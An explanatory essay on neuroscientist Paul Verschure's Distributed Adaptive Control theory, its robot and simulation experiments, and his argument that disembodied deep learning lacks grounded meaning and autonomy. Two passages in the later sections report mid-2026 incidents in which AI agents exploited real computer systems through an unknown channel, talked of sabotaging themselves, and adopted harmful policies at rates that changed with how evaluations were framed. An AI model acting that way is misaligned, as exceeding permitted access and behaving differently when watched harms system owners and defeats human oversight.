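# Paul Verschure's critique of deep learning and disembodied AI

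## The theory of the brain behind Verschure's criticism of AI

Paul Verschure is a neuroscientist and roboticist at Miguel Hernández University of Elche, in Spain. Since the early 1990s he has developed Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), a theory that treats the mind and brain as a layered control system for keeping a body viable through action. He judges current AI systems by this theory, so his objections to them are hard to follow without it.

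Verschure comes from Hilversum in the Netherlands and trained as a psychologist in Amsterdam and Zurich. According to Radboud University's *Paul Verschure appointed as professor of Neuroengineering*, he worked in Rolf Pfeifer's AI laboratory in Zurich, then in California with the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Terry Sejnowski. He founded his own group at ETH Zurich, then moved to a chair in Barcelona in 2006 and to Radboud in 2022. Throughout his career, he has used robots as bodies for models of neurons. In an interview with NeurotechEU, *From Curiosity to Neurotech*, he connects this method with the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people understand what they construct. According to BIYSC's short profile *Paul Verschure*, DAC also laid the foundation for the Rehabilitation Gaming System, a computer-based therapy for people recovering from a stroke.

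The AI that Verschure compares with DAC is mostly deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on data by adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce error. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built this way. Scaling means making such models more capable by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). According to the scaling narrative, this may be enough for general intelligence. Embodiment means having a body whose needs, sensors and movements shape what a system perceives, learns and wants. A rat is embodied in this sense, and a wheeled robot can be too if it has internal variables to regulate, such as its energy supply.

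### The problem of how to act

DAC starts from action. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) take from the physiologists Claude Bernard and Ivan Pavlov the idea that the brain's job is control, which means keeping the body and the outside world in balance by acting. They argue that such a system must first solve the H4W problem, which is to work out how to act given why, what, where and when. Suppose a hungry rat runs to the northeast corner of a box and presses a lever there after a cue appears. Hunger is the why, the lever is the what, the corner is the where, the cue gives the when, and running and pressing are the how.

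In older, symbolic AI, programmers defined an agent's goals, knowledge and possible actions in advance. Verschure and colleagues object that this leaves the origin of goals unexplained. In DAC, goals begin as bodily needs and develop through learning, until a person can want to dine at a particular restaurant or become an expert on Byzantine culture. Verschure and colleagues illustrate what they mean by a goal with a standard experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then pairs that food with nausea. A rat acting out of habit would keep pressing, but rats can stop, which suggests that they act on an internal representation of the outcome and its current value to them.

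### Four layers in a foraging robot

DAC has four layers: somatic, reactive, adaptive and contextual. The foraging robot in *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots* (Verschure, Voegtlin and Douglas, 2003) illustrates their different roles. The robot, a miniature two-wheeled Khepera, operated in an arena with a yellow wall and coloured patches on the floor. It had to visit lit areas as often as possible while avoiding collisions.

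The somatic layer is the body itself. It turns light, contact and changes in the body's own state into sensor signals and needs, passes these up, and carries out the movements that the other layers command. The Khepera's body had a colour camera and six front infrared sensors, which registered obstacles and ambient light.

The reactive layer responds to the simplest of these signals with built-in reflexes. A collision excites an internal state of aversion, and the robot turns away. Light excites an internal state of appetite, and the robot approaches. When neither state is active, the robot drives on and explores. The layer sends commands to the wheels and passes the aversion or appetite upward, where it serves as the first measure of good and bad. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control*, Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla, Verschure and colleagues (2017) accordingly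 derive reward from the agent's internal variables.

The Khepera had only two such states, and a pre-wired rule settled conflicts between them, but an animal may be hungry, thirsty and exhausted at once. Homeostasis, the regulation of a single variable around a set point, cannot determine which need comes first. DAC therefore includes allostatic control, which keeps several bodily needs within safe limits by anticipating them and trading them off. In the 2014 version of the theory, each need has its own control loop. For example, the need for security makes the home position attractive, while the drive to explore makes open space attractive. An allostatic controller adjusts the strength of these attractions as needs and opportunities change. Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues (2022), in *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, built a simulated agent whose drives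 compete in this way. The agent reproduced the paths of a rodent in an open field, though some other mechanism might produce the same paths.

The adaptive layer frees the robot from waiting for the bump. It takes in the colours from the camera together with the aversion or appetite from below. At first yellow means nothing to the robot. After several collisions with the yellow wall, yellow alone evokes aversion, and the robot turns before it touches anything. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. In the 2003 model the activity of the internal states, *s*, is

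*s* = *u* + *Wc*

where *u* is the signal from the reflex sensors, *c* is the activity that the colours evoke, and *W* is the set of connection strengths between colours and internal states. Learning changes those strengths by

Δ*W* = *η* *s* (*c* − *γW*ᵀ*s*)

where *η* is a learning rate and *γ* a fixed gain. The term *γW*ᵀ*s* runs the connections backwards and gives the sight that the robot would expect in its present internal state. The strengths therefore change only as long as the expected and the actual sight differ. They also change only while some internal state is active, so a colour that never accompanies anything good or bad leaves no trace. The layer sends its expectations and the associated actions upward. It also keeps a running average, *D*, of the mismatch between expected and actual sights.

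This kind of conditioning covers about a second. To plan a route, the robot needs the contextual layer, which switches on once *D* falls below a threshold, meaning that the robot's perception has become stable enough to be worth remembering. Whenever a learned sight interrupts the robot's wandering, the layer stores the sight and the accompanying action in a short-term memory that holds up to 25 such pairs. If the robot reaches a target, the layer copies the whole series, in order, into a long-term memory that can hold 64 series. It then compares what the robot perceives with what it has stored. If the best match is good enough and no reflex is active, that match supplies the next action. It also makes the next item in its series easier to trigger, so the robot replays the route step by step. A robot that once reached the light by way of a red patch and then a blue one can follow the same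 route after the light has gone out.

In *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, Verschure (2026) describes the two learning layers by the kind of cause each one learns. The adaptive layer learns which stimulus predicts which, while the contextual layer learns what the agent's own actions cause.

A later foraging robot passed through these stages in order. Its designers modelled each module on a part of the brain, such as the cerebellum in the adaptive layer and the hippocampus in the contextual layer. Guerrero Rosado and Verschure (2020), in *Distributed Adaptive Control*, report that in early trials the robot relied on its reflexes, wandered over much of the arena and collected little. In the middle trials it used landmarks on the floor and its paths grew shorter. By the end it drove nearly straight from home to the target and back.

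Three columns run through all the layers. The world column handles what comes from outside, the self column handles the states of the body, and the action column handles what the agent does. They divide up H4W, with what, where and when belonging to the world column, why to the self column, and how to the action column, which also needs its own where and when. In the robot's reactive layer, the three columns correspond to a collision, an aversion and a turn. In its contextual layer, they correspond to a remembered landmark, the goal of the route and the next move. In Verschure's current view, all other architectures, including today's large AI models, fill in only some of the cells of this grid.

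### How behaviour changes what a robot learns to see

The 2003 paper also contains the experiment that bears most directly on embodiment. Researchers usually treat learning to perceive and learning to behave as separate processes, and they look inside the brain for any influence between the two. Verschure and colleagues wanted to know whether that influence could also run through the environment. Their model has no internal connection through which the contextual layer could affect learning in the adaptive layer, so remembered routes could change the robot's perception only by changing where it went and what it encountered there.

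The team ran 1,000 simulated robots with the contextual layer enabled and 1,000 with it disabled. Each run had two cycles, and in each cycle the targets gave off a signal for 2,000 time steps and then stopped for 5,000. Both groups learned to avoid collisions. From the start of the second cycle, the robots with the contextual layer found many more targets per collision, as one would expect of robots that can remember a route.

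The adaptive layer followed the same rules in both groups but came to behave differently. With the contextual layer enabled, *D* was markedly lower and the connections changed slightly less. To find out why, the researchers measured entropy, which rises as positions or sensor readings become more varied.

| Measure in simulation | Contextual layer disabled | Contextual layer enabled |
|---|---|---|
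| Entropy of positions visited | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Entropy of sensor states sampled | 7.95 | 6.80 |
| Average number of oscillations around the threshold for contextual control | 6.31 | 3.86 |
| Average change in connection strengths | 0.026 | 0.024 |

The figures are consistent with a feedback loop. Following remembered routes keeps the robot on familiar ground, where it meets a smaller range of sights. These are easier to predict, so *D* falls. Contextual control requires a low *D*, so the robot keeps following the remembered routes. The effect on movement was modest, and even the robots with a memory wandered a good deal. For comparison, a robot that visited all positions equally often would score 15.4, and one that ran the shortest circuit between targets would score 11.2.

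A third condition tested whether the loop helps performance. The researchers froze the adaptive layer's connections once a robot had stored its first route. These robots could still store and replay routes, but their perception no longer adjusted to their experience, and they performed much worse than robots whose adaptive layer kept learning. The results with the Khepera were broadly similar. With the contextual layer disabled, it followed the wall and found the lit areas by chance. With the layer enabled, it used the patches to navigate, and the highest probability of moving from one given patch to another rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

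This is good evidence that feedback through the environment can organise perception without any internal help, but it doesn't settle whether brains rely on such feedback. The authors cite findings that fit, such as that place fields in the hippocampus (the regions of space in which a given cell fires) expand and shift with experience along the path an animal takes, but these are also compatible with feedback inside the brain. The experiment compared DAC only with versions of itself that had one part disabled or frozen, not with any other learning system. Most of the numbers come from simulated robots. The loop requires a learner whose actions determine its next input, and a simulated body was enough for that.

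### Other agents and the step to H5W

The Khepera robot's arena contained no other agents with goals. Verschure and colleagues noted in 2014 that a social world adds the question "who", which turns H4W into H5W, but they left that question aside.

Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, gives this step an evolutionary history. The earliest agents had only the physical problem of survival to solve. During the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago, many of the major animal groups appeared, and animals began to face other agents, first as predators and prey and later, in social species, as companions. Unlike a falling rock, a predator moves according to what it is after and what it has noticed, and its prey can observe neither. An animal in an H5W world therefore has to infer hidden intentions, and Verschure holds that this demand drove the evolution of complex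 nervous systems and finally of the social brain. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had already linked brain size to social complexity, but Verschure objects that Dunbar's hypothesis does not specify what such a brain has to control.

Verschure cites a result from computer science to show how hard the social problem is. The result concerns two agents that each see only part of a situation. Deciding whether any joint plan would earn them a specified reward within a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means that no efficient method can answer the question in every case. Verschure concludes that computation alone is not enough to enter social worlds. He argues that evolution replaced the problem with an easier one, in which animals settle for a policy that is good enough for their own survival. They also interpret the movements around them as the work of a limited set of agents with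 goals and beliefs, a bias he calls the intentionality prior. The mathematics is sound, but it concerns exact answers in the worst case. It does not rule out approximation, which he thinks animals use, and it gives no reason why an artificial system could not approximate too.

There is less direct evidence for the evolutionary story than for the layers. Moulin-Frier and colleagues proposed studying part of it by putting simulated predators and prey in one environment, giving all of them a DAC architecture, and seeing whether each side's learning forces the other to learn more. In 2017 this was a plan without results. Verschure's 2026 extension of the theory, DACva, adds a fifth, reflective layer to handle "who", which requires modeling oneself and others and extracting the norms that hold between them.

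## Why he holds that learning from data without a body falls short

The foraging robot learned to avoid yellow by colliding with a yellow wall. Verschure holds that a signal means something to a system when the system has tied it to its own needs and actions in this way. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this grounding. His case against AI without a body has four steps:

1. A signal or symbol means something to a system only if the system has grounded it in its own body's dealings with the world.
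2. Concepts, data, objectives and world models that people supply carry those people's meanings. Verschure calls the resulting difficulty the problem of priors: knowledge that a designer builds in is the designer's, and it limits what the system can come to mean or know by itself.
3. Deep learning models get their data and objectives from people, and they form their picture of the world from those data.
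4. More training of the same kind therefore does not produce epistemic autonomy, which is a system's capacity to generate its own meanings and goals instead of passing on those given from outside.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Verschure makes the points about grounding, priors and supplied objectives in different places, and he does not state the conclusion about further training in these words.

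### An objection first made to symbolic AI

Verschure directs his argument about grounding at symbolic AI. He says its programs relied on a ready-made model of the world and left out the body's part in giving symbols meaning. He cites the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could mean anything to a machine that only relates them to other symbols. Harnad compared such a machine to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

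For the problem of priors, Verschure cites his own articles from 1993 and 2003. Suppose a programmer gives a robot the symbol WALL and a rule to avoid anything the symbol applies to. The robot may never hit a wall, but the programmer divided the world into walls and other things and decided that walls are bad. If the robot meets a danger that the programmer did not foresee, it has no symbol for it.

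The problem also affects systems that reason with probabilities. In standard Bayesian decision theory, an agent that observes *o* should choose the action *a* with the highest expected gain:

*EG*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *o*) *g*(*a*, *s*), where *P*(*s* | *o*) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*) *P*(*s*)

Here *s* runs over the possible states of the world, *P*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives each state before observing anything, and *g* is the gain from an action in that state. The formula does not specify where the list of states, the prior probabilities or the gains come from. If an engineer supplies them, the decision depends on the engineer's knowledge. Verschure holds that DAC avoids this because its layers compute an equivalent result from models the agent has built through its own experience.

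Deep learning seems to avoid it too, since nobody writes the rules. In 2017 Moulin-Frier and colleagues, including Verschure, wrote that deep learning assumes very little about a task and makes up for that with an enormous amount of data. They asked a rival school, which wanted to equip machines with intuitive theories of physics and psychology, where such built-in knowledge comes from. They added that all these approaches, including deep learning, lacked embodiment.

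By 2026 Verschure was applying the objection to deep learning. He points out that the internal representations of current models are frozen once training ends. Tools or a searchable store of documents let a model do more, but it still cannot rebuild its representations from its own continuing experience. People also supply its objective, through a reward model, a fine-tuning signal or a prompt. In the companion paper, Verschure writes that the field "has still not mastered" the problem of priors it inherited from symbolic AI. His theory implies that a language model can relate the word "wall" to bricks, bruises and prisons very accurately, but that the importance of walls comes from the people who wrote its training text.

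The complaint about frozen representations applies to how models are currently built. A developer could let a model's connections keep changing during use without giving it a body. Some systems also produce their own training data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading players of the board game Go, trained partly by playing against itself. Verschure grants that such agents generate novel policies and pursue distant subgoals, but he objects that everything they compute still serves a reward specified from outside. His argument therefore depends mostly on this objection.

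Animals do not choose their starting point either, since they inherit reflexes and needs. Verschure also holds that evolution has hardwired people to see intentions behind events. The designers of DAC robots likewise chose the robots' reflexes and which signals would count as good or bad. Moulin-Frier and colleagues answer part of this objection by distinguishing reflexes, which shape learning through the body's own activity, from a ready-made theory of how objects and minds work, which leaves the agent much less to find out.

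In his later account of embodiment, Verschure holds that sensors and effectors may be informational as well as physical, so a system that exists only in cyberspace could count as embodied, but only if the deficit it regulates is its own. He requires that the system have something at stake, and he thinks engineers could in principle build such a system. He therefore does not object to software as such, or to inherited priors. It is hard to say what makes a deficit the system's own if an engineer chose the variable it regulates. Part of his answer is that a real drive must rise and fall with the system's need, whatever reward anyone gives the system.

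### Deep learning as a component

The 2017 paper proposed using deep learning. Moulin-Frier and colleagues argued that progress would depend on embodiment and on integrating different methods in one system. They drew much of their evidence for integration from deep learning's own successes. AlphaGo combined deep networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. Without the search, it still outperformed earlier programs but could not beat strong human players. Deep Q-Learning, which learned to play Atari games from screen images, did very poorly at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare and come late. Researchers made progress on that game by adding mechanisms for seeking novelty or setting intermediate goals.

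The team then placed well-known systems within DAC's layers:

| System | What it does | Place in DAC |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-based robots | Link sensors directly to motors | Somatic and reactive layers, without regulation of internal needs |
| Deep Q-Learning | Learns features of the screen, predicts their value and selects a move | Adaptive layer |
| AlphaGo | Does the same for Go and also searches ahead | Adaptive layer, with planning from the contextual layer |
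| Differentiable Neural Computer, a network with a separate memory | Learns relations, stores them and reasons over them | Contextual layer |

They also sketched how Deep Q-Learning could serve an agent with several needs. An agent should act differently when it is low on energy than when it is in danger, so it needs more than one policy. Both policies can use the same knowledge of what things look like, so the team suggested sharing the part of the network that processes images and giving each task its own copy of the later part, which estimates the value of actions.

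They argued for embodiment partly because they found existing tests inadequate. Many benchmarks showed the world from outside, allowed only a few possible moves and had little physical dynamics. They accepted that learning algorithms were reaching human performance on more and more of these benchmarks, and took this as a reason to build richer environments. They concluded that existing methods, taken together, already covered all the aspects of cognition needed for general AI, but cautioned in a footnote that this might not be enough to solve the problem.

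Verschure still wants deep learning as a component. In ADA-Collab, a project he is developing, multimodal models (which handle images and other inputs as well as text) supply perception and generate options within limits, while a separate core regulates the agent's needs. Nobody has yet built the full architecture to his specification. He also says DAC anticipated several ideas that machine learning later adopted, including learning representations without labels and learning from prediction error. In his view, current AI lacks the organisation that would join its "sophisticated industrial-scale components" into an agent.

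### An experiment on memory and learning speed

His group has also compared a DAC learner with simpler ones on sample efficiency, which is how much data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network through trial and error, using rewards, needs a great deal of data. Freire, Amil and colleagues (2020), in *Towards sample-efficient policy learning with DAC-ML*, cite agents that took up to 380 million episodes to learn some of the more sophisticated behaviours in a game of hide-and-seek.

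Episodic control, an earlier remedy, has the agent store what it did in past situations and reuse it in similar ones. A team at Google DeepMind showed in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) that agents using this method could learn faster than those using the deep reinforcement learning of the time. But classical versions lose the order of events because they store each pair of state and action in isolation, as *High-fidelity social learning via shared episodic memories enhances collaborative foraging* (2024) explains.

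DAC's contextual layer keeps that order. The 2020 program, DAC-ML, works much like the foraging robot but processes images with a deep network. Its reactive layer explores at random. Its adaptive layer is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and learns by reconstructing the image from that code. The contextual layer stores successful sequences as the foraging robot did. Its short-term memory holds up to 50 pairs of code and action, and its long-term memory holds up to 100 sequences. It also records the size of the reward each sequence led to.

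The program also shares the robot's bias towards continuing a sequence it has begun. What differs is the choice of action, on which all the stored pairs that match well enough vote. The probability of action *a* is

*P*(*a*) = Σ *vᵢ* (over selected pairs whose action is *a*) / Σ *vᵢ* (over all selected pairs)

where *vᵢ* is the reward that ended the pair's sequence, discounted exponentially the further the pair lies from that end. Actions that soon led to a large reward therefore get the most weight.

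The task was to find the centre of a simulated maze with coloured walls. The agent started each episode in one of the four corners, chosen at random, and saw only raw pixels from its own point of view. The reward began at 3 and shrank steadily with time. Freire and colleagues ran 20 simulations of 1,000 episodes each and compared DAC-ML with two other agents, one that explored at random and one that was DAC-ML without the bias towards continuing a sequence. The full DAC-ML reached its maximum reward in fewer than 1,000 episodes and learned to reach the centre in less time than either. Its choices also became steadily more consistent, unlike those of the version without the bias.

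The team developed the design into an algorithm called Sequential Episodic Control. Freire, Amil and Verschure (2021) reported in *Sequential memory improves sample and memory efficiency in Episodic Control* that keeping events in order reduces both the memory and the experience a learner needs. Verschure cites the 2025 journal version for the related finding that a controller storing sequences settles on a course of action, while one that treats events independently never does.

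The two versions of DAC-ML differed only in their use of order, so the comparison between them is good evidence that order matters. In the 2020 study, the researchers left a comparison with the best episodic methods of the day for later work, and none of their agents was a language model. They also did not test whether a learner needs a body with needs of its own. The agent operated in a simulation, a deep network provided its vision, and the researchers decided what counted as a reward. By the standard Verschure set in 2026, an agent that pursues a supplied reward lacks a drive of its own, so DAC-ML has no more claim to epistemic autonomy than the systems it was meant to improve on.

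### What he has written about language models and scaling

Verschure makes his most explicit statements about current AI in two papers published on 10 November 2026. In one, he describes AI systems as sophisticated transducers, meaning that they convert what people put in without adding a purpose of their own. He regards them as extensions of human agency, even when their operators cannot fully explain how they work. In the other, he writes that "claims of machine autonomy outrun the evidence".

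Verschure is also sceptical of the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out before they answer. He calls it a compressed translation shaped by human training, and denies that it is the internal state that controls the model's behaviour. He thinks people who take it for that state are over-interpreting it, much as researchers over-interpreted earlier neural networks.

He says less about scaling. He does not discuss in either paper how capability grows with computing power, data or parameters, or predict what larger models will be unable to do. He does conclude that computation alone is not enough to enter social worlds, but he bases this on the worst-case theorem about two agents, not on observations of language models. He also plans to compare ADA-Collab with a system that follows externally supplied rules. He predicts that the two will match on norm-conforming behaviour in simple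 tasks, but that a gap will widen as social situations become more complex, because "mimicry does not scale where interpretation is required". "Scale" here refers to the difficulty of the task, not the size of the model. His theory implies that a model's goals remain external however much data and computing power are added, but he does not claim that such a model will stop improving.

### The argument tested against recent results

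Recent results in mathematics rule out any general claim that a system without a body cannot discover new knowledge. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models generate computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models use the best ones to generate new programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. DeepMind described this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

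Language models also learned to write difficult proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by solving five of the six problems.

Verschure never wrote that disembodied models could not do mathematics, and the 2017 paper predicted that AI systems would keep beating benchmarks. The results still weaken part of the argument about the problem of priors. Even if supplied knowledge limits what a system can come to know, a system built on human writing improved on a method that mathematicians had known since 1969. A defender can reply that mathematics is a special case, because a program can check an answer without knowing what the symbols refer to. The physical and social world, on which DAC is based, has no such checker.

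Driverless cars are a better test of that reply. A car has sensors and motors, but its driving doesn't depend on needs like an animal's hunger or fear. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars therefore act skilfully among other agents without such needs. Driverless cars have also failed in ways closer to what Verschure would expect. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained that they had repeatedly got in the way of its crews, sometimes by driving into emergency scenes. A human driver would probably have understood what the firefighters needed. However, developers may be able to fix such errors with more data.

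Verschure's claim about whose goals and meanings a system has is easier to defend. People posed AlphaEvolve's problem, defined its terms and wrote the test for a good answer. The system had no needs of its own that depended on the result. Verschure can therefore accept the new method as a real discovery and still deny that the system had a purpose in making it.

His critics can answer that a human mathematician is in a similar position. She learns about matrices from teachers, works on a problem that others posed and has drives that evolution gave her. If she can still understand her own proof, it is unclear why inherited concepts should prevent a model from understanding one. Verschure's best response is that her work competes with her other needs. She can give up the problem because she is exhausted or has come to care about something else, and a decade wasted on it is a loss to her. This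 difference is real, but it concerns whether the proof matters to whoever produces it, and it does not show that the model fails to grasp what the proof is about.

The argument about goals holds up, though partly by definition. If epistemic autonomy excludes goals given from outside, training a model towards a supplied objective cannot by itself produce it, however capable the model becomes. The argument about meaning depends on accepting that symbols have meaning only for a system with a body and something at stake. A critic who thinks that correct and inventive use is enough for meaning has no reason to accept that.

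## The six capacities he says an autonomous agent needs

Verschure's two papers of 10 November 2026, in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, set out what a system would need to act for itself. He replaces free will with Responsible Autonomy, a graded achievement of control consisting of six capacities. In the first paper, he treats the history of philosophy as a series of proposals about how an agent must be organised, and derives each capacity from what went wrong without it. The second paper presents a set of tests for the six capacities and DACva, which specifies how a brain or a machine could implement them. In his 2019 talk *The self in action*, Verschure had already linked volition to moral responsibility and to concerns about AI.

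Verschure illustrates the capacities with the example of a person who finds a lost wallet while running to work, according to *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), an announcement from RUVID, a network of Valencian universities.

### Imagination, drive and alternatives

Active Decoupling separates an agent's internal activity from the causes acting on it, so that the agent can simulate what is absent. The person with the wallet, for example, imagines the owner discovering the loss. Descartes explained this separation by placing the mind outside physical nature. Verschure thinks Descartes was right about the separation but wrong to remove the mind from nature, since a physical system can run its own simulations. He grants that current AI models have a shallow form of decoupling, because they work on learned representations rather than raw input.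 But because those representations are frozen after training, he regards the decoupling as inherited from people.

Endogenous Drive is the internal need that gives an agent its goals. The person with the wallet also needs to get to work, and may consider whether returning it will make them late. Verschure takes the idea from Spinoza, who held that everything strives to persist in its being. In DACva, an agent scores each possible course of action, *ξ*, by what it would do for the agent's needs:

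*A*⁺(*ξ*) = Σₖ *α*ₖ⁺ *d*ₖ(*ξ*)  and  *A*⁻(*ξ*) = Σₖ *α*ₖ⁻ *d*ₖ(*ξ*)

Here *d*ₖ is how far the agent expects the action to reduce need *k*, from 0 to 1, and the *α*s are weights that learning cannot change. Each need counts towards either approach (*A*⁺) or avoidance (*A*⁻). The difference between the two totals is the net drive, and the smaller total is the conflict, *C*. An option with 0.3 for approach and 0 for avoidance has the same net drive as one with 0.8 and 0.5, but only the second involves conflict. Measuring conflict separately from net drive lets the agent hesitate over the second option and not over the first.

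Verschure concludes that AI systems lack this capacity entirely, since their objectives come from people and nothing inside them works like a need. He also cites incidents from mid-2026 in which AI agents exploited real computer systems through a channel that their designers did not know was open. Some agents facing an unsolvable task judged their own utility to be "near zero". Verschure infers that they had nothing to lose, even by sabotaging or terminating themselves. The episode fits his account, but it would also fit an agent that had a goal and could no longer reach it. How developers build these systems is better evidence for his conclusion than what the agents wrote.

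Leeway is the capacity to generate alternatives from one's own history and understanding of the world. The person could look for the owner, hand the wallet to the police or post a notice. A long-standing argument holds that nobody has alternatives if determinism is true, because every act then follows from the laws of nature and the remote past, neither of which the agent controls. Verschure accepts determinism and rejects attempts to rescue freedom with randomness, since an agent does not control a random event. In his account, the agent's brain generates the alternatives deterministically, and the agent's own learning history makes the difference to which one is selected. A determinist can reply that the learning history also follows from the remote past. Verschure says he has reframed the argument rather than defeated it.

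Verschure is not impressed by the randomness in language models. A model usually picks each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. He calls the resulting variety luck, because the options come from training data that people supplied rather than from the model's own history. This objection has less force against self-trained systems such as AlphaGo, where he relies instead on the objection that the reward comes from outside the system.

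### Norms and commitments

Normative Self-Governance is an agent's capacity to infer what other agents want and expect, include this among its own needs, and hold back impulses that conflict with it. The person with the wallet works out what others would expect and refrains from pocketing the money. Verschure compares an agent without this capacity to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "wanton", a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on.

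DACva adds norms to the same calculation as bodily needs:

*A*±(*ξ*) = (1 − *β*) *A*±phys(*ξ*) + *β* *A*±soc(*ξ*)

The formula applies to approach and avoidance separately. The first term covers physical needs, and the second covers social needs, weighted by *β*. A lower and an upper limit on *β* keep either term from vanishing. The social term has two parts. One is the response the agent expects from others, such as thanks or punishment. The other is the other person's condition, which the agent infers by running its model of itself on that person's situation. Verschure describes an agent with only the first part as "a competent social strategist". Someone who returns the wallet only because a shopkeeper is watching acts like this, while someone moved by the owner's distress has both parts.

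Agents also revise norms by departing from them. An agent remembers the outcome of each departure and adjusts how much weight it gives the norm next time. The shared norm changes only when many people's departures accumulate. Verschure therefore counts the ability to disobey for one's own reasons as part of self-governance.

He holds that current AI conforms to norms without governing itself by them. Developers impose the norms through training, and the system doesn't work them out through dealing with others or revise them by testing them. His evidence again comes from the mid-2026 incidents. In replayed scenarios, models adopted harmful policies at rates of 31 to 82 per cent. When the scenario made clear that it was real, the rates fell but remained in the tens of per cent, and malicious uploads stopped. Verschure concludes that the models were responding to how the evaluation was framed,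 not to a norm of their own. But a norm against real harm would also make models behave differently in exercises and in reality, much as people do things in a war game that they would never do in a war. It is harder for such a norm to explain the harmful policies that models still adopted when the scenario was clearly real.

Language models also pick up many unwritten norms from ordinary text, which is at least part of what Verschure means by extracting them. A norm's outside origin can't be the whole problem, because he concedes that an indoctrinated person could have Normative Self-Governance. He requires that the agent can revise the norm and weigh it against its own needs. An AI system without needs can't do this weighing, so much of his criticism about norms depends on his criticism about drive.

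Diachronic Integrity keeps an agent's intentions and commitments coherent over time, so that it continues to pursue a distant goal despite distractions. If the person with the wallet has always been honest, they are unlikely to keep the money and throw the wallet away. Verschure thinks that breaking a promise damages this capacity as well as the other person's interests, because it leads the agent to give more weight to its own needs and so changes its character.

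He regards the long context windows and added memories of current models as approximations of this capacity. They hold more text, but in his view they don't give a model a lasting commitment that resists interruption. Of his six verdicts, this is the one that progress in engineering could most easily overturn, since agents can already pursue a single software task for hours. He accepts that self-trained game players may have part of this capacity and something close to Active Decoupling, but he judges that they lack the other four because their reward is external.

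### Ownership, consciousness and responsibility

Experiential Ownership is the capacity to recognise one's thoughts, decisions and actions as one's own and to tell them apart from what other agents or physical events cause. The person knows that they were the one who decided about the wallet. DACva scores ownership, *ρ*, by comparing what the agent projected with what happened:

*ρ* = (1 − *κ*) *q*(*ε*ₒ) + *κ* *q*(*ε*c)

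The intention error *ε*ₒ is the gap between the expected and actual distance to the goal. The control error *ε*c is the gap between the errors the agent predicted and the errors that occurred. The function *q* equals 1 while an error stays within the agent's usual tolerance and shrinks as the error grows beyond it. The weight *κ* rises as the agent nears the goal, so the intention matters most when the agent is far from the goal. Because the agent can also compute a predicted score before moving, it can own a plan it never carries out.

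Some evidence supports treating the two errors separately. Verschure cites a study of people with chronic stroke in which a system enhanced the movements of the weak arm to match what they intended. They used that arm more afterwards and still regarded the movements as fully their own. This supports the prediction that people can regard a movement as their own when they only partly control it, provided it does what they intended.

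Verschure argues that even if a current AI system had intentions, it would lack a closed loop that compares intention, action and outcome with a model of itself. He concludes that nobody has a principled basis for crediting or blaming it as the author of its actions.

Ownership also connects consciousness with responsibility in his theory. In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that brain activity builds up before people become aware of intending to move. Many readers took this as proof that conscious will is an illusion. Verschure replies that consciousness reviews actions afterwards rather than triggering them. He thinks it assigns credit and blame, and so changes what the agent will do next. Someone who kept the money from a wallet and later felt ashamed would approach the next wallet differently. On this view awareness should come after action, because an agent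 can't check an action against a norm while carrying it out.

The argument is a reply to people who infer from Libet's result that conscious thought does nothing. A machine could record its errors and adjust its later behaviour without any experience, so the argument doesn't show that the review has to be conscious. Verschure sets aside what experience feels like and uses "experiential" to mean that the agent makes the attribution from its own point of view.

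### How DACva arrives at an action

DACva's fifth layer, the reflective layer, models other agents and then uses the same mechanisms to model the agent itself. This self-model can differ from the agent's actual state, and Verschure uses that difference to explain hypocrisy, weakness of will and the false stories people tell about their own motives.

A process called the cascade runs through the upper layers and joins the six capacities together. Verschure summarises it in one equation:

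(*Ξ*, *ξ*\*, *a*) = CESP(*Ψ*, *u*)

On the right, *u* is the current input from the world and the body. *Ψ* is the agent's whole state, which includes its needs, its memories, its model of the world and its confidence in that model. On the left, *Ξ* is the set of candidate courses of action, *ξ*\* is the one the agent commits to and *a* is the resulting action. Each candidate is a chain of remembered units, and each unit joins a perception, a value and an action. CESP stands for the four stages:

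1. Compression turns the present situation into a compact code and retrieves a first set of related memories.
2. Expansion recombines these into possible courses of action, including some the agent has never tried.
3. Selection makes the candidates compete until one leads.
4. Projection checks the leading candidate and, if it passes, turns it into movement.

In the last stage, the candidate must meet three requirements. It must form a single coherent plan, and the agent's predictions must have been reliable in similar cases. The size of the candidate's net drive must also reach a threshold, *θ*₀ + *ηC*, where *θ*₀ is the basic requirement and *η* sets how much the conflict, *C*, raises it. Suppose *θ*₀ is 0.2 and *η* is 1. Of the two options with a net drive of 0.3, the one without conflict meets the threshold. The other has a conflict of 0.5, so it needs a net drive of 0.7 and fails.

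After a failure, the cascade returns to expansion and searches for other options. If nothing passes within a fixed number of steps, or if the agent's trust in its own model is too low, the reactive and adaptive layers keep control of behaviour. Trust falls faster than it recovers because relying on a bad model can be fatal, which is worse than the delay that doubting a good one usually causes.

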